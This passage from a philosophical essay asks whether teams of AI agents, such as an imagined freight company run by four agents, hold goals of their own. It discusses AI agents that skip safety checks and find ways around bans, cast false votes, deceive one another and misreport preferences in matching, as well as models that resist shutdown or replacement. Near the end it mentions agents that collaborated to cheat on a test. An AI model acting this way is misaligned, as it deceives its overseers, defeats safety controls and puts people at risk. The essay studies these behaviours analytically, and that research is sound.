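The VCG figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sum of citizens' utilities, which the country maximizes, has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The researchers knew in advance that a perfect translation existed, so the remaining error reflects how well they estimated it. Median voting is better evidence because the country still behaved much like one agent without that guarantee.

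Under the random dictator, the country acts on one person's consistent preferences in any single draw, so it is strongly goal-directed. But the next draw may put someone else in charge, so anyone predicting the country's behavior over many draws has to model a succession of agents rather than one. A freight company could have the same problem if its manager agent took its priorities from whichever colleague had written to it last.

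The baseline was also easy to beat, since it ignored the interventions. The experiment did not include a neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without assuming that countries were agents, and such a network might have done just as well. The results show that the agent model can summarize the effects of these interventions, but not that its predictions were good because it assumed agency.

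The simulated countries also decided only one thing, their level of pollution. Nobody blocked one means to see whether a country would find another, which is the behavior that matters most in deciding whether the freight company has a goal. The models describe situations in which every policy has settled into a stable response to the others, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that learning agents can cycle instead. The models would not describe well a company that switches between two delivery plans every month. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and leave applications to groups of language-model agents for later work.

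### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied language-model agents but measured how closely they were connected, not whether they had a collective goal. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game in which each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total overshoots the target and then undershoots it, so the agents need to respond differently from one another.

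Riedl ran 600 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 for each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and some advice on guessing. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum engineer who loves classical music. The third included the personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

The main measure was *synergy*, information about the future that agents' guesses provide only when combined. Suppose two agents each guess high half the time, independently, and the next total is too high if and only if exactly one of them guessed high. Knowing one agent's guess doesn't help predict whether the total will be too high, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. To rule out accidental patterns, Riedl compared the games with scrambled versions, made by swapping guesses among agents or shuffling blocks of rounds.

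Riedl found more synergy across all the games combined than in the scrambled versions. About 32 percent of the groups showed it individually on a measure based on pairs of agents, but only about 3.5 percent did on a measure based on the group's total error. That is below the roughly 5 percent expected by chance, so the evidence on the second measure comes from combining the games. The agents' joint guesses helped predict the group's later error only under the prompt to think about others, which was also the prompt under which agents took on the most distinct roles.

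Some of these findings depend on the statistical method. In a finer-grained analysis with one correction for trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl compared the games with simulated agents that just kept halving the range, the result reversed. Riedl considers this comparison the stricter test of coordination, but synergy is hard to measure in short games.

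The three prompts also produced no significant difference in how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that agents' guesses had in common, predicted success on its own. Groups did better when they had both. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need members who contribute different things while staying aligned on the same objective.

### Why integration is not yet a goal

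The groups with the plain prompt show why we cannot infer a goal from synergy. Their agents' guesses were statistically connected, but Riedl found little coordination toward the target. The freight company's pricing and fleet agents could be just as closely connected while they kept undoing each other's work.

A measure of information also does not depend on direction. If we relabeled every "too high" as "too low", the amount of synergy would stay the same, so a group that reliably hit its target would have as much synergy as one that missed it by a mirror-image pattern. Riedl calls synergy a structural property that can arise in systems as simple as a spreading contagion, and warns against reading sophisticated cognition into it.

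Riedl's prompts told every agent to help its group reach the mystery number, so even a perfectly coordinated group would have been pursuing a goal that each member had been given. To test whether the group has a goal of its own, an experimenter could force one agent to guess 50 in every round and see whether the others lowered their guesses to compensate. The experimenter could then move the target, or give the agents different instructions and see whether the group pursued a goal that none of the instructions contained. Riedl varied the prompts but did not obstruct the agents in this way.

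### Can an observer always find a goal?

The main objection to the predictive view is that predictive success is too easy to achieve. We can predict a lectern's behavior by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* gives the usual reply that a system has goals only if we need the intentional stance to predict its behavior reliably and in quantity. We don't need it for a lectern, because physics predicts the lectern's behavior just as well.

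This reply invites another objection, which Dennett illustrated with a Martian scientist who can predict everything from physics. The Martian never needs the intentional stance, so people might seem to have beliefs for us but not for the Martian. Dennett's definition of a pattern offers an answer, because a short description of human behavior exists whether or not the Martian uses it. The same answer applies to an overseer with enough computing power to simulate every agent in a company.

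A more technical worry is that, with a sufficiently complicated translation between the members and the group, an observer might fit a one-agent model to almost anything. What the observer attributes to the group would then come from the translation. Jørgensen and colleagues place few general limits on translations and say that further limits should depend on the context. The network in their simulation has about 260,000 adjustable numbers. Millhouse (2021) suggests a suitable limit: a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can interpret the system as having it. The VCG countries would meet this limit easily despite the large network, because a short program could compute each country's preferences by adding up its citizens' preferences.

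Two good descriptions may also disagree. One observer might say that the freight company wants to keep its trucks moving, and another that it wants as much paid work as possible. Each could be right about eight restrictions in ten and dismiss the other two as noise. Dennett accepts that there might then be no deeper fact about which description is correct, even if they conflict over something very important. Ritchie finds this hard to accept, because when we ask what a company believes, we want an answer that doesn't depend on the interpreter. Ritchie suggests that Tollefsen's view may need an idealized interpreter who doesn't make our mistakes.

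Interventions can break many of these ties. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. To find out why the sign draws a crowd, we can change the lettering and then the meaning, or put the same sign in a city where few people read English. If the size of the crowd depends on whether people understand the sign and hardly at all on the typeface, an explanation in terms of beliefs has passed a test it could have failed.

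The freight company's owner could do something similar by finding a customer who will pay for ten trucks to stand in a yard all week. The company should take the contract if it wants paid work and turn it down if it wants its trucks moving. The two descriptions had made the same predictions only because moving trucks and earning money had always gone together.

Someone still has to choose which interventions to try, and good average accuracy can hide a poor choice of interventions. A description that is right about nine restrictions but wrong about the ban on postponed checks may still predict the company's behavior very well overall. An owner worried about brakes would do better with a description that is right about the ban, even if it is wrong about several other restrictions.

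## Whether members' strategies explain away the group's attitudes

An owner may predict the freight company well by attributing a goal to it and still wonder whether the goal explains anything. If the four agents' desires and their expectations of one another explain everything the company does, then attributing attitudes to the company itself is only a convenience. Pettit thinks some groups cannot be explained through their members in this way, but the philosopher Lars Moen, who has worked out the eliminativist case in detail, thinks we should explain them this way.

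### Three kinds of fiction

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes three ways of denying that groups are really agents and rejects all three.

People who call group agency an *expressive* fiction think that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor for its members' beliefs. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, cites the legal philosopher John Austin, who spoke of groups as agents only "for the sake of brevity of discussion". Pettit accepts this account for bond markets and electorates but rejects it for organized groups, because a company with consistent judgments must sometimes hold one that most of its members reject, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

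On the *pragmatic* view, the agency really belongs to whoever speaks for the group. This is plainly right about a group with a dictator, but Pettit again uses the discursive dilemma to reject Hobbes's idea that a majority could speak for a group in the same way.

A *theoretical* fiction is a modeling device. Scholars of international relations might predict a country's defense spending from its "beliefs" about a rival's plans, while assuming that a detailed account of the people involved would make those beliefs unnecessary. Pettit answers that a system is an agent if we can reliably interpret it as one, provided its attitudes are not simply its members' attitudes relabeled.

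Moen accepts the discursive dilemma and agrees that a group's judgments can differ from its members' sincere ones. But it doesn't follow that the group controls its judgments, because the members may know how their votes will be combined and vote accordingly.

### A false vote on the new route

Under the premise-based procedure, the freight company opened its new route although the fleet and safety agents were against it.

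Suppose the fleet agent foresees this and cares more about keeping the route closed than about giving its honest opinion on profit. It can vote as follows.

| | Is it profitable? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet agent | No (but believes yes) | No |
| Safety agent | No | Yes |
| Company's judgment | No | Yes |

The route now stays closed, and the company's log lists it as safe but unprofitable. Anyone who took that entry as the company's belief about profit would be misled, because two of the three agents expect the route to make money.

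The mistake would show up in later predictions. Suppose the road authority installs crash barriers, and the fleet agent becomes convinced that the route is safe. It now wants the route open, so it votes honestly on profit. The company's judgment on profit changes from no to yes, although nobody has learned anything new about revenue or costs. We can explain this change by what the fleet agent was trying to achieve, but not by treating the company as an agent that forms beliefs about profit from evidence about profit.

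Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, works through the same pattern of votes in a university committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure. Moen has both dissenting members misreport, though one would be enough to block the decision, and draws a more ambitious conclusion. List and Pettit had stressed that the same individual judgments can produce different group judgments under different procedures, which seemed to give the procedure a role that no member plays. Moen argues that strategic members can cancel this effect. Applied to the route, the argument gives these results:

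| | Fleet and safety agents care most about the decision | Fleet and safety agents care most about a premise they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Stays closed | Opens |
| Vote directly on opening | Stays closed | Opens |

Both procedures give the same result in each column. What the agents care about determines the outcome, and they misreport whenever honest votes would produce a different one.

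The right-hand column, however, depends on an odd assumption. To vote for opening the route, the fleet agent must care more about whether the company calls the route profitable than whether it calls the route unsafe. An agent that cared about both reasons equally would not clearly gain from that false vote. The left-hand column is more plausible, because committee members often care most about what the committee decides.

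Members can also control the result before anyone votes, by choosing the questions. The manager agent can keep the route closed by asking only whether to open it, or get it opened by asking about profit and safety separately. Moen attributes the result to whoever sets the agenda, even if they choose not to exploit this power.

### When a group denies what all its members believe

Strategic voting can also make a group reject something that every member knows. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen imagines a three-member political party voting on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming, whether this would be a reason for the party to support cutting emissions, and whether it should support cutting them. All the members believe that the gases cause warming. The two who oppose the cuts vote to deny it anyway, to make it less likely that the party will have to support a policy they dislike.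 Their denial wins by two votes to one and becomes the party's position.

List and Pettit require an agent to form beliefs that generally fit the evidence available to it, and they describe members as the group's "eyes and ears". Moen objects that members may lie. An individual can form a false belief because the evidence was misleading or hard to collect, but the party had the evidence and its members chose not to pass it on.

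A person might also deny climate change to avoid giving up a comfortable life. Moen replies that such a person is not made up of smaller agents with their own beliefs and an interest in deceiving each other. Moen also rejects List and Pettit's comparison of a group's members to a brain's neurons, because neurons aren't agents and don't anticipate how others will vote.

Another answer, open to someone who takes the intentional stance, is that the party's official statement need not be its belief. An observer might predict the party very well by assuming that it wants to avoid emission cuts and will say whatever helps, much as we might interpret a dishonest person. Moen holds that we have no good reason to think the group's judgment differs from its sincere belief, but a record of convenient denials could be such a reason. This answer helps Dennett's approach more than List and Pettit's, because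 it gives up the assumption that a group's procedure reveals what the group believes. The observer also ends up attributing to the party a goal that the two dissenting members already have.

### Can the group's decision still be a cause?

A more general argument against group attitudes applies whether or not the agents lie. Their votes and the rule for combining them are enough to bring about whatever the company does, so the company's decision seems to have nothing left to cause. This is the *exclusion argument*, which Jaegwon Kim made famous in a debate about whether mental states can cause anything that brain states do not already cause.

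Frank Jackson and Pettit answered such arguments with the idea of *program explanation*. When water boiling in a sealed flask cracks the glass, a particular molecule may strike the blow that starts the crack, but the temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will. In their terms, the temperature "programs" for the crack. We learn from the temperature, but not from the history of that one molecule, that the flask would have cracked even if the molecule had been elsewhere.

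List and Peter Menzies went further by treating a cause as something that makes a difference. Roughly, the effect occurs if the cause is present and doesn't if it is absent. Suppose the freight company decides to open a route and the fleet agent sends trucks. The trucks would still have gone if a different combination of votes had produced the same decision, but they would have stayed in the depot without the decision. So the decision makes the difference, rather than the exact combination of votes. This case reverses the exclusion argument, because the more detailed description fails to identify the cause.

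This is a good answer to the exclusion argument, which would otherwise apply to the members too. A chip's physical states are enough to produce the fleet agent's output, so an individualist who used the argument against the company would also have to stop explaining anything by what the fleet agent wants.

But this is only a partial answer to Moen, whose argument doesn't rely on exclusion. Moen accepts Jackson and Pettit's view that explanations at different levels can complement each other, but argues that strategic voting often makes the group-level explanation uninformative. In the vote with the false report, "the company decided against the route" still explains why no trucks go there, and would do so whichever agent had cast the false vote. "The company believes the route is unprofitable" does not explain the decision in the same way, because the supposed belief would disappear if the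 fleet agent changed its mind about safety. Program explanation therefore supports attributing the decision to the company, but not the stated reason for it.

Once the fleet agent votes strategically, even the decision is less interesting, because the company does what two of its three agents wanted all along. "The company is against the route" can again simply summarize the majority's view.

The unplanned goal of keeping the trucks moving could be a better case for the realist, because nobody votes on it and so nobody can misreport a vote. If the trucks kept moving whichever agent was finding ways around the checks, a goal of the company's could explain why. But under Moen's principle of parsimony, we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behavior, so we would first have to check whether the agents' separate instructions explain why the trucks keep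 moving.

### If the members simply vote honestly

Strategic voting is possible under almost any rule. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if an election can have at least three outcomes, every rule either lets one voter dictate the outcome or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on logically connected yes-or-no questions.

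But an opportunity to gain by lying is a threat only if someone wants to use it, so Moen considers two ways List and Pettit hope to get honest votes. First, a group could choose a procedure that suits what its members care about, such as voting directly on the decision if they care only about the decision. The members would then have no reason to lie, but their preferences would still settle the outcome, as in the table above.

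The other way is to get members to prefer honesty itself. List and Pettit suggest a culture in which people approve of sincere votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen doubts this would work, because members would have to know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and condemn insincere votes. They are unlikely to condemn an insincere vote that gives most of them what they want.

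Yet Moen concedes that if members did prefer honesty, the group's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and understanding the group would "require us to treat it as an agent". This may concede too much, since the honest votes and the rule would still determine the company's judgment. But the concession makes Moen's case against group agents depend on how members behave. Moen can point to familiar motives people have for voting strategically, but an AI agent's owner can write "report your honest judgment" into every prompt, so we need evidence about how AI agents vote.

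### Do AI agents misreport to get their way?

Moen's explanation applies to an AI agent only if the agent favors some outcome, can foresee how a false report would help bring it about, and is willing to make one. An agent might come to favor an outcome by acting for someone. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to express particular people's preferences in a process for finding consensus. If the fleet agent represented a truck owner who opposed the new route, it could favor a vote against the route. But training an agent to express someone's preferences is different from training it to misstate them for advantage.

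There is little direct evidence on whether language models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 small elections in which a model knows its own assigned preferences, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a false one would help. The researchers published the design without results from any language model and found no peer-reviewed study that had made these measurements. They calculated that a randomly chosen ballot would improve the result in 22 percent of the elections where improvement was possible, so a model would have to exceed that rate to show any skill at manipulation.

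The closest evidence comes from matching, where a central procedure pairs applicants with places. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, assigned preferences over possible partners to agents running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, then asked them to submit a ranking, which could be false. The agents knew everyone's true preferences. They reported truthfully in nearly all cases under deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship, two rules where an applicant can never gain by lying. They often misreported under the Boston rule, which gives priority to applicants who ranked a place first, so that honestly listing a popular first choice can lose an applicant a good second choice.

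This pattern suggests that the agents' honesty depended on the rule. An agent that always told the truth would have done so under the Boston rule too, while one that lies only when it helps would look perfectly honest under the other two. A false report can also help under the premise-based procedure, as it can under the Boston rule. But some of the misreports were probably mistakes, since Gemini's rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70 and 90 percent under top trading cycles, another rule where lying can never help. The agents were also seeking places for themselves, which may give them a stronger reason to misreport than a preference about what a company should do.

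It is easier to show that a lying agent can do damage. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to piece together the facts of a story from evidence scattered among them. When the researchers assigned one agent to deceive the rest, the share of the other agents' votes for the truth fell by about 51 percentage points. Because the deception was assigned, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would choose to deceive. The damage also differs from the kind Moen describes, in which voters know the truth and vote against it, because the voters in this experiment had lost track of the truth.

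### Agents that misread one another

A group's public judgment can also differ from its members' private ones when no member is trying to win. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four AI agents 480 workplace decisions, such as whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. Each agent first decided privately, then read vague comments, written for the experiment, that hinted at what the group thought. It then gave a public decision and guessed what the others had privately decided.

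All nine models tested did worse in public than in private. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 77.6 to 61.2 percent correct, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B from 77.0 to 29.2 percent. In 10 to 47 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right in public. Neutral comments lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score only to 75.2 percent, so the hints mattered more than the extra text. The same model's guesses about the other agents' private majority were wrong 77 percent of the time.

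When Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed the agents one another's private decisions, most of the agents that had abandoned a correct answer returned to it. The researchers consider this consistent with the agents having misread their peers. But an agent that follows the majority would also return to the correct answer on learning that most of the others had chosen it, so the result does not establish why the agents abandoned it.

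The experiment gave no agent a favored outcome, so Moen's strategic explanation does not fit it well. But the experiment also gives little support to List and Pettit. A group tracks the facts poorly when its public judgments follow vague hints instead of the evidence its members already have, and we can explain its errors by what each agent read and how it responded.

Explanations based on the members' preferences are also weak if those preferences are unstable. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem that set individual interests against the group's. The models answered alone, and the choice was described in two logically equivalent ways. They chose a particular option in 4.3 percent of answers under one description and 68.8 percent under the other. If the fleet agent's opposition to a route depended on the wording of the question,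 "the fleet agent wanted the route closed" would be hardly more reliable than "the company believes the route is unprofitable".

The freight company's owner could test whether a suspicious vote was strategic. Suppose the fleet agent says in private that the route is profitable but votes that it isn't. The owner could rerun the vote with the same messages from the other agents, but announce that a direct vote will decide whether the route opens. If the fleet agent had lied to keep the route closed, it would no longer need to deny that the route was profitable. If it had been following its colleagues, it would probably deny it again.

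## Whether the AI members have goals themselves

When people vote on a new route, an individualist can explain the result by what the voters wanted and stop there, because nobody doubts that people can want things. But the freight company's fleet agent is a language model with a prompt, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system wants anything, so it is less clear where the explanation should end.

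When the staff are AIs, the ultimate explanation for the skipped safety checks could lie with the humans who own, deploy or instruct the agents, with each running agent and its role instructions, or with the trained model behind several agents.

### Ending with the humans

In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports on a symposium where Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI agents adapt to their surroundings but pursue goals that others assign to them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, another speaker, considered current AI systems more like artifacts, which get their purposes from outside, than like living things. On this view, the freight company has no goals beyond those of its principals, and its skipping of checks is a malfunction, like a thermostat overheating a house.

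This ending is attractive because it keeps responsibility with people. Timaite and Castelle warn in *Agents without Agency* that talk of AI agency can shift blame from companies and developers onto opaque models. But who should answer for the unchecked trucks is a separate question from why they went unchecked. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though they didn't want anyone bitten.

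Calling the result a malfunction explains little. The owner wanted safe deliveries, a contractor may have told the safety agent to clear its queue, and an AI developer may have trained the underlying model to finish tasks promptly. None of them wanted unchecked trucks. The label also doesn't help the owner predict what will happen after a ban on postponed checks. The fleet agent might start splitting long trips into short ones, whereas a broken thermostat, once repaired, does not look for another way to overheat the house.

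A goal assigned by someone else is still a goal. A human dispatcher may pursue a manager's punctuality target ingeniously. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that humans mostly set the end goals of current AI systems, but note that the systems form their own plans and sub-goals. The fleet agent may have adopted keeping the trucks moving as a sub-goal in order to be punctual. At the symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want.

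### Ending with the running agent

People used to human staff will probably prefer to treat each agent as a member with its own goals. Chalmers defends a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that we interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, if each role at the freight company has its own continuing thread, the company has four members, even if one model produces all their words. The safety agent wants, or quasi-wants, to clear its queue, the fleet agent wants punctual trucks, and the drift results from their interactions.

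But a running agent may not be a single thing either. In a paper on how the law could identify AI systems, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances of several models. The fleet agent might use one model to plan routes, another to check the plans and a third to write to customers. It would then be a small organization itself, and an individualist who says only members have goals would have to deny that the fleet agent has any.

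### Ending with the trained model

The individualist could look for goals one level down, in the trained model. If one model fills all four roles, a habit from its training may appear in all of them. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose which goals to pursue while learning a task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and instances of the same model varied little.

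On this account, the freight company's checks might lapse because its model prefers closing tasks to doing them properly, and the same could be happening at every other company that uses the model. But a shared model does not guarantee shared goals. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, points out that the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could support both a polite, helpful character and a sneaky one.

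Training can change which of these things a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its running process or its objective, after removing anything that expressed a preference. The trained versions were still more likely than the original models to reject proposals to end whatever they identified with. The increase was 45 percentage points for weights and 52 for the running process, but only 8 for the objective.

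Versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74 percent of answers when an identical copy would take over the work, but in only 18 percent when an unrelated model would. A fleet agent like this might accept a restart but object to a change of model. But Hao and Ho tested choices in short written scenarios, so we don't know how such an agent would behave after months in a company. Discussing similar experiments in *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) also notes that a model can adopt a boundary without that boundary being the true one. Individualists rarely have to choose among a person's body, memory and motives, which normally stay together, but they need to defend such a choice for a language model.

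### Testing whether a model does its best

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability to reach it. In this study, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

*(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)*.

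Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimeters, the model could reach 18 if it used all its abilities, and it actually reaches 17. It scores two-thirds because it gained 2 of the 3 centimeters it could have gained over the random average. A clumsier model that could reach only 16, and does, scores 1.

Finding out what a model could have done is difficult, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and tested them separately. To choose the tallest blocks, for example, a model had to measure them with an unreliable instrument, and it could repeat each measurement any number of times. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers that a model with those errors would build if it always picked the blocks it estimated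 to be tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes despite random distractions.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports early 2025 tests of how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their capabilities toward a given goal. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped the one model tested this way, but did not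 make it fully goal-directed.

These results suggest that the freight company could have drifted without any rival goal. A safety agent that inspects records carefully when this is its only job might inspect them carelessly when it also has to release trucks. However, the study covered only goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given the models other aims, such as finishing promptly, that compete with accurate measurement, so what looks like low effort could be effort toward one of those aims. The models they tested are also old, and they left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

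A single agent can also drift from its goal over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

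### Looking for a goal inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behavior and examined its internal activity. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move one square at a time through a grid with walls to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

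The model also picked up keys it didn't need. With no door in the grid, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only those moves might have thought it wanted keys.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe recovered a blurred map, with the goal roughly in the right place. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have pursued its goal sensibly with a poor map. But overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves somewhat better than the reconstructed one did, at 87 percent against 82.5 percent.

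Finding information inside a model does not establish that the model uses it. When the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered all its layers at once. They consider the causal link between these internal states and behavior an open question, and say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

### Doubts about individual agency

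Some philosophers think no experiment of this kind could reveal a real goal. At the symposium, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) add in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the models cannot plausibly have the intentions needed to give their words literal meaning. Xabier Barandiaran holds that an agent must maintain itself and have outcomes that matter to it, and he suggested that current AI is intelligence without agency.

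These objections require more than the definition of a goal does. A fleet agent might meet that definition without understanding anything or caring what happens to it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar distinction. It allows us to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense, but urges more caution about consciousness.

Rajcic and Søgaard's (2025) doubt is harder to set aside because it also applies to the undemanding sense. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they ask what a mouse wants when it runs toward a piece of cheese. It could want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each answer raises further questions. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures how well a model of an agent fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. They warn that looking for goals inside AI models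 risks "reifying" the goals, which is the same objection individualists usually make to talk of groups.

To show that goals have no distinctive internal signature, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from the weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against work like that of Arghal and colleagues, because they examined one model's activity during a task instead of comparing the weights of many networks. The problem of the mouse remains, but it is no worse for companies than for single agents.

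Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is a property of individuals. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people confer agency on one another, and sometimes on machines, by treating them as answerable for what they do. On this view, neither the fleet agent nor the company would be an agent in itself. This may be right about accountability, but whether the fleet agent will find a way around a ban does not depend on whether people call it an agent.

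Other recent accounts divide agency into kinds or degrees. Sebo distinguishes three kinds. Minimal agency requires goal-directed and adaptive behavior, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them. Chai and Railton describe seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, which a system can have to varying degrees. They allow that an organized group of agents may itself be capable of agency. The freight company might remember more than any of its members but monitor its own conduct less well.

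*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* classifies agency as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. It treats a corporation's legal agency as conventional and an individual AI system's as controversial. A court would therefore find it easier to treat the freight company as an agent than to treat its fleet agent as one, but this does not settle which of them has goals.

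### If behavior is enough for a member

People who say that the fleet agent wants to avoid late deliveries usually base this on its behavior, because it keeps finding ways to avoid them. If the whole company keeps finding ways to keep its trucks moving, the same kind of evidence supports attributing a goal to the company. This is the parity argument, and it relies on predictive success, the standard of the intentional stance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a version from Goldstein and Lederman that applies to any "system", not just individuals.

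The philosopher Manuel Velasquez held that people have intrinsic intentionality, because their beliefs and purposes reside in conscious minds, while groups have only "as-if" intentionality. This gives an individualist a reason to attribute goals to human staff rather than to their company. An individualist who doubts that language models are conscious cannot use the same reason to attribute goals to the fleet agent rather than the company, since both would have goals only in the as-if sense.

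The parity argument is a good objection to anyone who accepts behavioral evidence of goals for members but refuses on principle to consider it for groups. It does not show that the company has a goal. Researchers can run a single model through thousands of controlled tests, while an owner may have only one company and a few months of records. The fleet agent's goal might predict those records as well as a company goal would.

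The best reply is that behavior should not be enough to show that the members have goals either. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about it. Researchers can look for such a mechanism in a trained model's internal states. A company may have only messages and rules, so an individualist could say that the explanation should end with its members.

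Stopping here would be principled, but the evidence for it is still incomplete. Arghal and colleagues could read a map and parts of a plan from their model's activity but could not reliably redirect the model by changing that activity. The reply also fits the running agent better than the trained model, because the map appeared only while the model was processing a particular grid.

### Could a shared log hold a goal?

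A company's messages and rules may also be internal states of the relevant kind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire apply to language agents, whose designers give them written representations to serve as beliefs and desires. If a sentence in the fleet agent's own memory file can count as its desire, it is not obvious why a sentence in a file that all four agents use could not count as the company's desire.

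The owner could test this. Suppose the shared log contains the line "no truck should stand idle for more than an hour", and the owner deletes it overnight without changing any prompt. If the next day trucks start waiting for their checks, the line was helping to guide the company. If the agents notice the idle trucks and write the line back, the company is also stabilizing the goal. If nothing changes, the line probably wasn't guiding the company, or the agents had copies of it elsewhere.

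A pattern of activity inside a model does nothing until the rest of the model processes it, so it is a weak objection to say that a log does nothing until an agent reads it. An individualist could better object that the log's readers may have goals of their own. The fleet agent could ignore an inconvenient line or add a misleading one, and there is no good evidence that anything similar happens between the layers of a network. A shared record can therefore serve as a goal only as long as the agents reliably act on it.

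The unplanned drift at the freight company is a harder case, because no message there mentions skipping checks. This does not rule out a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research suggesting that mice can represent their progress through a task without representing the goal. The company's records might likewise include a timetable with one-hour turnarounds and a list of trucks exempt from checks because they are "on trial". Together these would keep the trucks moving, though neither states that aim. The timetable and list might also be left over from old habits. To find out, the owner could change both, impose a new restriction, and see whether the agents still find a way around it.

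## What AI teams have done: an experiment and an incident

The freight company is imaginary, so we can adjust its story to suit a theory. Two real cases from 2026 are a harder test of the theories. In the first, researchers gave the same jobs to single AI agents and to teams of agents. In the second, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and spent several days working together, mostly on ways to cheat on a test.

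Cases like these can support three conclusions: that the group produced bad results without having a goal of producing them, that many of its members shared a goal its principals never set, or that the group had a goal of its own. Only the third would count against individualism.

### The same job for one agent and for a team

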